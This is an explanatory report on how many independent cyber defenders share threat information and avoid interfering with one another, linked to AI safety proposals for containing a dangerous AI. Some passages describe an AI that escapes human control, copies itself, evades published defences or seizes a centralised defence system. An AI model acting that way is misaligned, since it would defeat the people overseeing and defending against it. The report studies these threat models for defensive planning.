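# Deconfliction and information sharing among many independent defenders

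## What it means for many defenders to hunt one adversary

Deconfliction means checking, before acting against an adversary, whether the action would interfere with or repeat someone else's work against them. In June 2013 Microsoft and the FBI acted against Citadel, malware that thieves used to steal online banking details, and seized more than 300 internet domains that a Swiss security researcher had already taken over from the criminals, according to Computerworld's *Oops. Microsoft takes down some researchers' servers along with Citadel botnet sites*. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Angers Security Researchers With Boisterous Botnet Bust* reported that data from those domains had been going to Shadowserver, a non-profit that supplies data to internet providers and national response teams.

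Microsoft and the researcher were on the same side, and each had a sensible plan, but one plan wiped out part of the other. Such collisions are one drawback of having many separate organisations pursue the same adversary. The benefits include more places to look from, more kinds of expertise and more legal powers. Cybersecurity and policing have the longest record of how these benefits and drawbacks compare. This now matters for AI too, because several well-known AI safety proposals rely on many AI-equipped defenders to contain a single dangerous actor, but include little detail on how those defenders would avoid interfering with each other.

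### The basic terms

A defender is any organisation or person working to find, block or stop an adversary. Defenders include companies, independent researchers, police forces, intelligence agencies and AI laboratories. An AI-assisted defender leaves most of its searching, analysis or response to AI systems. A hunt is an effort by one or more defenders to locate and stop a particular adversary, as distinct from general security maintenance.

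Hunters mostly follow indicators, the technical traces of an attacker that others can search for or block. Examples in the UK Government's *Cyber-threat intelligence information sharing guide* (2021) include network addresses, domain names, email addresses and file hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents). Attackers who break into one bank often try the next with the same tools, so a trace from the first break-in can let the second bank recognise them. According to the guide, this information is most valuable when the victim shares it immediately, before it goes out of date.

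A takedown is the removal or seizure of the servers, domains or accounts an adversary uses. It often involves a sinkhole, a server controlled by a defender that receives traffic meant for the adversary. Malware on an infected computer regularly contacts a domain name to fetch instructions. A defender who gains control of that domain, through a court order or with the help of the company that registers it, points it at the sinkhole. The infected computers then contact the defender's server, and the defender can see from their network addresses who is infected. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* records that in 2025 the company and its partners seized about 2,300 domains belonging to Lumma, a malware operation, and redirected more than 1,300 of them to sinkholes.

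To outsiders, a sinkhole can look just like the criminal server it replaced, usually by design. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Damballa explained in Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Can Incur Collateral Damage* that researchers hide their sinkholes so that criminals will not flood them with traffic. This also makes it hard for other defenders to tell whether an address is hostile.

An embargo is an agreed period in which everyone who knows of a finding keeps it secret. In the usual case, the finder of a software flaw tells the maker, and both keep it secret until a fix is ready. Free-riding means using what others contribute to a common effort while contributing little or nothing.

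Fratricide, or blue-on-blue, is harm that one defender does to another's operation, evidence or tools. The word comes from the military, where it means killing one's own side. Nuclear planners also used it for warheads, because the blast and debris from one can destroy the next in the same attack. American and Soviet planners therefore had to space out the arrivals, since sending more warheads at one target could waste some of them.

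Deconfliction is also a military term. Aircraft and artillery shells share the air over a battlefield, and someone has to keep them from colliding. One method is the kill box, a defined volume of space where pilots may fire on surface targets without further clearance because friendly ground troops stay out of it. Countries that are not allies can also deconflict. The United States and Russia backed opposite sides in the Syrian war but kept a line of communication open to avoid mid-air collisions.

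*JP 3-12*, the US military's joint doctrine for cyberspace operations (2018 edition), applies the idea to networks. It defines deconfliction as coordinating the use of cyber capabilities with other commands, agencies and foreign partners so that their operations do not interfere or conflict, and it recommends measures similar to those that coordinate fire on land, at sea and in the air. The comparison is imperfect because radar can show a pilot the other aircraft, while a defender may mistake another defender's sinkhole for an enemy server. The doctrine is also written for commanders who answer to a common authority, or at least to allied ones, and not for unrelated defenders such as a bank, a Swiss blogger and a police force.

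### Shut the adversary out, or watch?

A defender who finds an intruder in a network can remove the intruder immediately or wait and watch. Removing the intruder stops the damage, but it also shows the intruder that somebody noticed. A capable intruder will return by another route with new servers and malware, making the indicators the defender has collected much less useful. Watching can reveal the other victims, where the stolen data goes and who gives the orders. Meanwhile, the damage continues, and the intruder may do something worse than expected.

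Military planners call this judgement intelligence gain/loss. *JP 3-12* calls for a gain/loss assessment, wherever practicable, before US forces manoeuvre or attack in adversary or neutral networks, because doing so could expose the sources and methods of anyone collecting intelligence there. The same judgement applies when forces defend their own networks. Local staff can remove some intrusions without help, but against a sophisticated state, according to the doctrine, gain/loss considerations may favour leaving the intruder in place for "careful observation of the threat while limiting its maneuver".

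A rough formula makes the disagreements easier to see. Suppose the intrusion does harm *h* per day, the defender expects to learn something worth *v* by watching for *t* days, and *r* is the expected cost of an unpleasant surprise in the meantime. Watching is worth it if

*v* > *h* × *t* + *r*.

All of these quantities except the number of days depend on the defender, so defenders can all have the facts right and still choose differently. For a bank, *h* is its own customers' money and *v* is small, since a bank cannot arrest anybody. A police force needs evidence that will stand up in court, so its *v* is large, and the losses fall on other people. An intelligence agency may place an even higher value on access that lasts for years.

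Defenders may disrupt a botnet (a network of infected computers under one controller) for different reasons. Christian Seifert and Dave Dittrich of the Honeynet Project, a security research group, told Dark Reading that a small team may do it only to study how the botnet recovers, and may not need a court's approval if the risk to others is minimal. A team that wants the operators in prison has to go through a legal process. The group's code of conduct asks researchers to consider before a takedown whether it would jeopardise law enforcement investigations, according to Dark Reading's *Controversy Erupts Over Microsoft's Recent Takedown Of A Zeus Botnet*. That is the right question, but researchers can answer it only if the police disclose what they are investigating, and the police often have good reasons not to.

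Once several defenders have found the same target, they cannot really make this choice separately. Watching works only while everyone who could act holds off. A single takedown ends it for all of them, so in effect the least patient defender decides, possibly without knowing there was a choice to make. *JP 3-12* acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that the number of other agencies and foreign partners at work in cyberspace complicates the gain/loss assessment.

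### One dangerous actor, many defenders

In most cybercrime, a bungled hunt costs money. The subject matters more in AI safety because people fear what one actor might eventually be able to do.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gave the fear its best-known form in a thought experiment called "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have built one with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Most people would never try. But he argues that any large population contains an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would destroy civilisation even if it meant great harm to themselves, and that if the weapon were so easy to make, a few of them would be enough to do it.

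Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably intercept individuals and small groups, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary as widely as they do now. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The unattractive remedy for the easy-nukes kind of danger is preventive policing so thorough that it would need real-time surveillance of the whole world.

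Threats of punishment do little to deter people who accept their own destruction. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes a similar point about an AI system that has escaped human control. Deterrence requires an adversary that weighs consequences and changes course to avoid them, and a system that can copy itself and secure its own computing power may not respond to sanctions, lawsuits or even force. The paper therefore calls for dedicated teams, with resources in place beforehand. Defenders who cannot deter an adversary have to find and stop it, or make the world resilient enough to withstand it.

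People in the AI industry have long hoped that many defenders could find and stop an adversary without a world surveillance state. Elektor Magazine quotes OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman predicting in 2015 that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors", much as the good majority of people contains the bad minority. David Brin (2026), in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, wants AI systems to hold each other accountable through competition, as rival lawyers and businesses do. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, sees the greatest risk in concentrated power and argues for spreading AI capabilities widely.

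In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, all building AI for defence and sharing their progress. If one of them produces a rogue AI, that AI "will face several good AIs of at least equal capability" instead of dominating the planet. A multilateral body would coordinate the laboratories, which would keep their defensive methods from the public because a rogue AI could read about them on the internet and design attacks to get around them.

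That last condition is hard to meet because the laboratories must share a great deal with each other without revealing anything to the adversary, and each new member is one more place from which the secret can escape. Bostrom describes the same problem in the easy-nukes story, where the physicist Leo Szilard can persuade colleagues to stop publishing only by explaining the danger, which spreads the dangerous knowledge. With AI, the secret can also escape through training. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that developers already train AI systems on the practices that defenders use to detect malicious behaviour.

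Some people who want many AI systems do not want them to hunt. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) objects to a scenario in which one superhuman AI overwhelms humanity, because the scenario gives the attacker great powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, prefers to "armor the sheep", with cleaner air, fewer software bugs and early detection of new viruses, and to rely less on hunting the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a centralised defence system and use it to attack. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, agreed that armour is better where it is available, but replied that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers because body armour for everyone is not feasible. This seems right as far as it goes. Better armour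 makes hunts less urgent, but few people expect it to make them unnecessary.

Kokotajlo's other doubt is whether some of the good AIs will in fact be trustworthy and keep pace with the strongest system. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind it would lose. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that six months matters little if a takeover needs physical infrastructure that takes years to build. Reasoning alone can't settle this, but Bengio's argument clearly depends heavily on the defenders having "at least equal capability".

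Adding defenders can raise the chance that at least one spots the adversary in time. If each defender has a one in ten chance and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* defenders succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 88 per cent for twenty defenders and over 99 per cent for fifty. These odds are impressive, but less so in Bostrom's scenario, where many people might attempt an attack, because fifty defenders would still miss about one attempt in 200.

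Adding defenders helps less when they share blind spots. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that AI monitors built on the same foundation model (the general-purpose system underneath) share a blind direction, and that adding more copies doesn't improve detection along it. Only monitors that observe in truly different ways help. This is a theorem about a model of finance and isn't based on measurements of real monitors, but the same logic applies to defenders hunting an adversary. Abram Demski raised a related worry in reply to Buterin, that even thousands of leading AI companies would train on similar data with similar methods. If twenty defenders each have a one in ten chance of finding the adversary and their blind spots are identical, their combined chance is still one in ten.

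The same arithmetic works against the defenders when any one of them can spoil the hunt. If each of twenty defenders has an independent one in ten chance of striking too early or accidentally revealing something, the chance that at least one does so is again 88 per cent. Catastrophic stakes make this worse. An AI that can copy itself may survive a premature takedown that removes only some of its copies, and it will then know that somebody is looking for it. But waiting to find every copy gives it time to act.

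Having many defenders can undermine a hunt in four ways. First, defenders withhold findings, because a finding may be worth money or a future arrest to whoever holds it alone, and because free-riders will use it without sharing anything in return. Second, they duplicate each other's work, so many teams search the obvious places while harder ones go unsearched. Third, they commit fratricide by attacking something another defender is secretly using, as Microsoft did with the Swiss researcher's domains. Fourth, they leak, since each additional defender gives the adversary another way to learn of the hunt, whether through betrayal, through carelessness, or by noticing what the defenders have started to block.

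## How information sharing centres work and what they deliver

Governments have worked longer on getting defenders to share what they find than on any other problem in a hunt. In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63) to protect power grids, banks, telephone networks and other systems that the United States depends on. Private companies owned most of these systems, so the government could not see many of the attacks on them. The directive told officials to encourage the owners to create an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, which would collect reports from companies, remove sensitive details and pass the results to industry and government. The directive suggested that the ISAC copy some features of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which tracks disease outbreaks across the country.

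The drafters had a single centre in mind, but industries set up their own. Financial companies launched the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC) in 1999, and electricity companies, hospitals, airlines and others followed. The United States now has more than two dozen ISACs, and FS-ISAC has members in over 70 countries. Dividing them by sector makes sense because similar organisations attract similar attacks, although attackers can target more than one sector. According to the UK Government guide, a bigger group circulates more information than a smaller one, but less of it is relevant to any one member.

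The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments. It grew out of a New York State initiative in 2003 and is now run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security. Its members range from states to small towns where one person looks after all the computers. For most of MS-ISAC's history, members paid nothing because the federal government covered much of the cost, whereas banks pay fees to belong to FS-ISAC.

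### One report, step by step

Suppose an employee at a bank opens an email attachment that installs malware. The bank's security staff notice the employee's computer contacting an unfamiliar domain every ten minutes. They isolate the computer and record four indicators: the sender's email address, the attachment's fingerprint, the domain, and its network address.

Before sharing these, the staff remove anything that identifies the employee, the customers or the bank's internal systems. This takes some judgement. If the attackers sent the email from a hijacked account, the sender's address belongs to an innocent person, but other banks need it to find the same email. US law requires companies to remove personal information only if it is not directly related to the threat.

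Next, the bank gives the report a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, which shows how far recipients may pass it on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version of the protocol, which has four colours and a stricter variant of amber.

| Label | Who may see the report |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it directly, such as the people in a meeting |
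| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A red label would be of little use here, because recipients could not pass the indicators to the colleagues who run the firewall. A clear label would let the attackers read the report too. Amber is a reasonable choice. Unlike amber+strict, it would let a security company that belongs to the ISAC use the report to protect the small credit unions among its clients.

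A Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label is only a request, and nothing technical stops a recipient from forwarding the report to a journalist. The system depends on members trusting each other, which is why the UK guide recommends building relationships before a crisis, preferably in person. TLP also doesn't cover how recipients may use the information, so some groups add a second label, the Permissible Actions Protocol. At its strictest level, defenders may search their own records but may not block or connect to a reported domain, since the attacker could notice either.

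The bank then submits the report through the ISAC's web portal, a mailing list or an automatic connection. It may not want other banks to know that someone broke in, so sharing programmes often hide the source. In the federal government's automated programme, the operator removes the submitter's identity from the indicators and has to get consent before revealing it to other federal bodies.

Analysts at the centre check whether the indicators are new to them and whether they are malicious. Malware often contacts a well-known website just to test its internet connection. If the bank's staff included that site by mistake and every member blocked it, the ISAC would cause a small outage. But checking takes time, and the attackers may have moved to a new domain by the afternoon.

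Finally, other members load the indicators into their mail filters, firewalls and monitoring systems. They can also search old records for them. A second bank may discover that one of its computers contacted the domain three weeks ago, and find an intrusion it had missed. This is probably the most valuable thing an ISAC can do in a hunt, because the second bank already had the evidence but didn't know what to look for.

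### Formats for machines

Staff could not copy thousands of indicators a day from emails by hand. Two standards that the US Department of Homeland Security originally developed let computers exchange them instead. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a language for describing threats. A STIX entry for the bank's domain would contain the pattern to look for, the date it starts to apply and perhaps the date it stops, a confidence rating, and a link to a separate entry describing the malware. It can also carry the TLP label. Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII) is a set of rules by which one computer asks another for new STIX entries or sends its own.

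MISP, originally the Malware Information Sharing Platform, is free, open-source software for storing and exchanging indicators. An organisation can run its own copy and connect it to other members' copies, so that a report entered in one place appears in the rest. MISP also compares new reports with old ones. If two companies report different attacks that used the same server, MISP links the reports, which may be the first sign that both companies face the same adversary.

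Officials told the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general that security vendors still support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII inconsistently. As a result, some federal agencies receive indicators they can't load into their own tools.

### What the government's own exchange has delivered

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a way to receive threat information from companies. In 2016 the department launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free, voluntary service now run by its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A participant signs an agreement, connects a server, and sends and receives indicators automatically. AIS is easier to assess than the ISACs because the Act also required inspectors general to report every two years on how agencies share threat information.

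The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The totals include both indicators and defensive measures, such as instructions for blocking an attack.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
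| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In 2024 the inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through AIS had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* attributes most of the fall to one federal agency, which had supplied about nine million indicators and stopped because of unspecified security concerns about moving data into AIS. CISA also paused its promotion of AIS in May 2022 without explanation. One major organisation learned of the programme only through its own research.

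Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one cybersecurity company, which joined in March and supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of those in the collection for federal agencies. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the total of 10.3 million very likely counts the same indicators twice. Without that company, the total would have been about 1.5 million, not much more than in 2023. AIS has in effect depended on one large contributor at a time, first a federal agency and then a private company, and its output collapsed when the agency left.

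The number of participants may understate the programme's reach, since some are ISACs that can pass indicators on to their own members. The number of indicators is a poor measure of whether they helped anyone. AIS had the most participants in 2019 and 2020, but the inspector general found that the information shared in those years was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. CISA has since added a score to each indicator so that recipients can ignore the doubtful ones.

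Participants have told CISA that they can cope with the volume but struggle to pick out what matters to their sector. Some of their security equipment can store only a limited number of indicators, so they have to choose which to keep, and some participants skip uncategorised data. Federal agencies gave other reasons for holding back. Some share only with other agencies, some have rules that limit them to their own sector, and some doubt they have anything unique to contribute.

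Sharing classified information has not worked better. In 2023 CISA gave a few infrastructure companies 2,315 classified indicators through a separate programme. In 2024 it gave them none because it had concluded that the likely successes did not justify the expense and staff time.

The inspector general's auditors asked 135 AIS participants for their views, and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. They said AIS was useful and helped protect their systems, but those who replied are probably the ones who use it most.

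The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, takes a more favourable view of the law as a whole. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. As evidence, GAO noted that agencies had written the required procedures, removed personal information and built tools for sharing. These are real achievements, but they all concern the sharing itself rather than its effects.

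Neither GAO's 2025 review nor the inspector general's tested whether organisations that receive shared indicators suffer fewer break-ins or smaller losses. This would be hard to measure, partly because blocked attacks leave little to count. Organisations that choose to join a sharing group also probably take security more seriously than others already, so they might lose less even if the group did nothing. An ISAC with a waiting list could avoid some of these problems by connecting new members in random order and comparing those already connected with those still waiting. Without such a comparison, the claim that sharing reduces losses rests on sensible reasoning and members' own accounts.

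Several of the experts consulted for GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI, and the report includes better sharing of threat information among its 16 policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the experts also said that uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools.

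### What the 2015 Act protects

A bank's lawyers may object to sending that report for several reasons. A customer might sue over the disclosure. Competition authorities might question why rival banks are exchanging information. A journalist or the attacker could request the report from the government under freedom of information laws, and a regulator could use it as evidence of poor security.

The Act deals with each of these. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act protects companies from liability when they monitor their systems, take defensive measures and share information in the ways it authorises. It also shields this sharing from antitrust law and exempts the information from federal and state disclosure rules. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the Act restricts how regulators can use what companies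 share. The protections cover exchanges between companies as well as reports to the government, and companies don't have to use AIS to qualify. In return, they must remove unrelated personal information. Recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act.

Sharing under the Act is voluntary. A separate 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report certain incidents and ransom payments, but those reports go only to the government and only after the damage is done. The rule that puts this requirement into effect missed its October 2025 deadline and was still under White House review in November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times.

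The 2015 Act expired on 30 September 2025, after the ten years Congress had set. A government funding bill revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days, until a second funding bill on 3 February extended it to 30 September 2026. This renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that shared information during the gaps were therefore protected in the end, but they couldn't have known this when they shared it.

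A third stopgap moved the Act's expiry to 11 December 2026. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reported that on 8 December the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again.

The main obstacle to a longer renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's Homeland Security committee. His objection is largely to the agency CISA, which he accuses of trying to influence what social media platforms removed during the Biden administration, and has little to do with threat information. The Biden administration denied that this work infringed free speech. Paul told Roll Call that he would support a long-term renewal if it came with an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, for example by "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters".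 Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the Act, which people in Washington call "CISA 2015", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul may simply be using a popular bill to get something he has wanted for years, which is a normal way to legislate. The Trump administration shares his view of the agency's past work but has asked Congress for an extension without conditions.

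On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups wrote to the leaders of the armed services committees, asking them to include a ten-year extension of the Act in the annual defence bill. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so fast that defenders keep up only if they share information quickly and widely, and that sharing at this speed "depends on the legal certainty" the Act provides. The House version of the bill includes the extension but the Senate version does not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Paul will lose the chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027. Maggie Hassan, his expected successor, co-sponsored one of Peters's bills for a ten-year renewal.

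The lapses have led to nothing like the outcome the Congressional Research Service warned of, that private exchange of threat information and the market for security services "may collapse" without the Act's explicit authorisations. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which security companies share threat information. He argued for renewal before the first lapse, in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (Daniel, 2025). In October 2026 he told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting.

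This is useful evidence because Daniel supports the law and had an incentive to report damage. It's still a weak test, because the protections were missing for less than seven weeks in total and companies with existing sharing agreements had good reason to expect Congress to restore them. A permanent expiry could have quite different effects.

Simply renewing the Act would also leave its 2015 definitions unchanged, and they do not mention AI. Daniel would like them to cover distillation attacks, in which someone sends an AI model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. He thinks the present wording could arguably cover much of what defenders need to share about AI. But a cautious lawyer at an AI laboratory may not want to rely on that reading, and AI laboratories would be important members of any group hunting a dangerous AI system.

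### The end of federal money for MS-ISAC

Information sharing centres need money for analysts as well as legal protection. In 2025 CISA ended its funding agreement with the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC. CISA now offers state and local governments grants, free security tools and direct help instead, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). MS-ISAC still exists, but it started charging its members in October 2025.

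A spokesperson for the Center for Internet Security said the cuts would leave these governments vulnerable to foreign attackers. The organisation had a financial reason to object, but its members' security is clearly weak. In a 2024 survey, 80 per cent of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Only 35 per cent of local governments met a benchmark for good security practice, compared with 46 per cent of state governments.

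The new arrangement also serves a different purpose, since a grant or a free scanning tool helps one county protect itself, while a sharing centre tells other counties what that county saw. Fees are a further problem because the poorest governments are the most likely to drop out, and each one that leaves stops sharing what it sees. An attacker who practises on small towns before moving on to a state agency would then be harder to spot early.

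AI may make up for some of the missing staff. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot with OpenAI in which state and local governments, along with MS-ISAC, will use OpenAI's technology to find and confirm vulnerabilities, decide which to fix first and help fix them. This should help a town with one overworked technician. Like the grants, though, it mainly strengthens each participant's own defences.

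### The European Union

European financial institutions have tried to solve some of the same problems through membership rules. In February 2020 a group of payment and settlement companies, central banks and major service providers, together with Europol and the EU's cybersecurity agency, agreed to set up the Cyber Information and Intelligence Sharing Initiative. Members exchange reports through a central MISP server in Luxembourg. The group excludes regulators altogether, whereas American companies rely on a statute to limit what regulators do with their reports. Member central banks must separate their security staff from their supervisors. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, now explicitly allows financial companies to exchange threat information within trusted communities. To address the problem of members who take information without sharing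 any, the Euro Cyber Resilience Board's *Cyber Information & Intelligence Sharing Initiative* (2020) has most outside applicants spend a year as prospective members while the others evaluate how much they participate. A single objection at the end of that year can keep an applicant out.

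## Why defenders withhold information, and how the Cyber Threat Alliance makes them contribute

The European group puts applicants on probation because members usually do better by withholding information. Suppose a sharing group has 50 members, and a member that shares a report loses 10 units of value through staff time, legal risk and any advantage it gives up to competitors. Every member, including the one that shared the report, gains 1 unit from it. The group gains 50 units in total and loses 10, but the member that shared the report ends up 9 units worse off.

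If all 50 members share one report each, each has a net gain of 40. A member that withholds its report while the other 49 share theirs gains 49. A member that shares when nobody else does loses 9. Withholding leaves a member 9 better off whatever the others do, so self-interested members share nothing and all miss out on the gain of 40.

This is the standard problem with public goods. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and if nobody can stop others from using it. National defence is the usual example. A threat report meets the first condition, since any number of banks can block the same domain. It doesn't fully meet the second, because a sharing group can refuse to send reports to members that contribute nothing. A member that must share in order to receive anything loses 10 by sharing and gains 1 from each contributor, so it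 gains overall once more than ten members contribute. Such a group is hard to start, because the first few contributors lose out until enough others join.

Making reports easier to share may not be enough to get selfish members to share them. Software that removes names and formats the report might reduce the burden of sharing from 10 to 3, but a selfish member will still withhold the report until the burden falls below 1.

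### Withholding when sharing costs nothing

Defenders may withhold information even if sharing it is free. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each spend money to protect one set of data, such as customer records, and share some fraction of what they learn from that spending. A firm's chance of a break-in falls as it spends more, and as the other firm spends and shares more, but each extra dollar helps less than the last. Each firm tries to minimise the total of its expected losses and spending. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn deliberately assumed that neither firm profits when the other is hacked, because they were looking for less obvious reasons to withhold information.

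In the simplest version of the model, a dollar of shared spending protects the recipient exactly as well as a dollar of its own. Let *x*₁\* and *x*₂\* be what the two firms would spend alone, and θ₁ and θ₂ the fractions they share. Firm 1 then spends

*x*₁ = (*x*₁\* − θ₂*x*₂\*) / (1 − θ₁θ₂).

Suppose two firms would each spend 100 on security on their own, and each shares half of what it learns. Each then spends about 67 and gets another 33 worth of protection from the other, so both are as safe as before for two-thirds of the price. If firm 1 stops sharing, firm 2 has to go back to spending 100. Firm 1 still receives half the benefit of that spending, so it needs to spend only 50. Firm 1 now spends about 17 less than when both shared, while firm 2 spends about 33 more.

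Firm 2 faces the same temptation. Gordon and colleagues proved that when each firm chooses how much to share, the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm gains by changing its own choice) is for both to share nothing. Sharing hurts the sharer because it lets the partner spend less, which leaves the partner with less to share in return.

Forcing the firms to share would save both of them money, but it wouldn't necessarily make them safer. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a break-in rises slightly, from about 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. This is worrying for a hunt, because defenders that expect warnings from others may search less themselves.

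The paper proposes charging each firm for the losses that the other firms actually suffer, and paying it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those firms would expect if everyone spent and shared ideally. A firm that withheld a useful warning would then pay for the resulting damage. If every firm spends and shares ideally, the charges and subsidies cancel out on average. But the organiser would have to verify every member's losses and know how each firm's spending affects its risk. A bank also seems unlikely to agree to pay for a break-in at a rival.

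Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by adding customers to the model. Two competing firms first choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Customers buy more from a firm if they trust its security. Their trust rises if they know the firm learns from its rival, but falls if information it shared leaks out. The fear of leaks had some basis, as in January 2003 the security company NGSS broke off relations with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's findings to third parties.

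In this model, when one firm shares more, the other responds by sharing more and spending more on security. Large firms share more than small ones. More surprisingly, close competitors share more than distant ones. Firms selling nearly identical products tend to cut prices to win each other's customers, but sharing information makes customers more willing to buy from the rival. The rival can then raise its price, which lets the firm that shared raise its own. Firms also share more when one joins and commits itself before the other decides.

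These results depend heavily on customers valuing a firm more because its rival shares information with it. If they don't, the same equations give no sharing at all. Partial sharing is also close to being built in, because the model rests on the assumption that a little sharing does more good than harm and complete sharing does more harm than good. The model may suit security companies, whose customers ask where their information comes from. It probably suits banks less well, since few people choose a bank for its ISAC membership.

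### Finding the adversary and keeping the secret

Both models concern security in general, but a hunt involves several tasks, and free-riding affects them differently. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public goods differ in how individual contributions combine. Another economist, Hal Varian, later applied the idea to computer security.

| Kind of good | What determines the result | Example from a hunt |
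|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Everyone's contributions added together | Removing hundreds of criminal websites |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Keeping the hunt secret |
| Best shot | The largest contribution | Finding the adversary |

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good was a sea wall around an island, where each landowner maintains one stretch. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the rest is. His example of a best-shot good was the defense of a city by several missile batteries against a single incoming missile, which only one battery needs to hit.

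Finding an adversary is close to a best-shot good, because once one defender has located the adversary's server, nobody else needs to. Adding defenders should therefore help, but only if they search. Suppose a search costs 10 and always succeeds, and success is worth 15 to every defender, including those that didn't search. A lone defender would certainly search, but if there are several, each would rather leave the search to another.

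Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. A defender that searches gains 5 for certain. One that waits gains 15 if somebody else searches and nothing otherwise, so the two options are equally good when there is a two-thirds chance that nobody else will search. If defenders all behave alike and can't consult each other, there is a 44 per cent chance that neither of two defenders will search. With 50 defenders, each has less than a 1 per cent chance of searching, and the chance that nobody will search rises to 66 per cent. A large group can therefore do worse than a pair at a best-shot task. Real defenders are in a better position, because customers pay many of them to search and they can talk to each other.

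Keeping a secret is a weakest-link good because any one member can give it away, so there is little point in being much more careful than the least careful member. A group that wants to keep a secret should therefore stay small and spend its money on training or excluding its least careful members, whereas a group that wants to find the adversary should recruit widely and give its best searchers whatever they need.

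Even finding the adversary is a pure best-shot task only if the finder can act on the discovery or tells someone who can. Two researchers at Cambridge measured the effects of finders doing neither.

### The phishing study

A phishing website imitates a bank's login page to collect customers' passwords. Banks hire takedown companies to get these sites removed, usually by persuading whoever hosts them. In the 2000s, each takedown company compiled its own list, or feed, of phishing sites from spam, bank reports and other sources.

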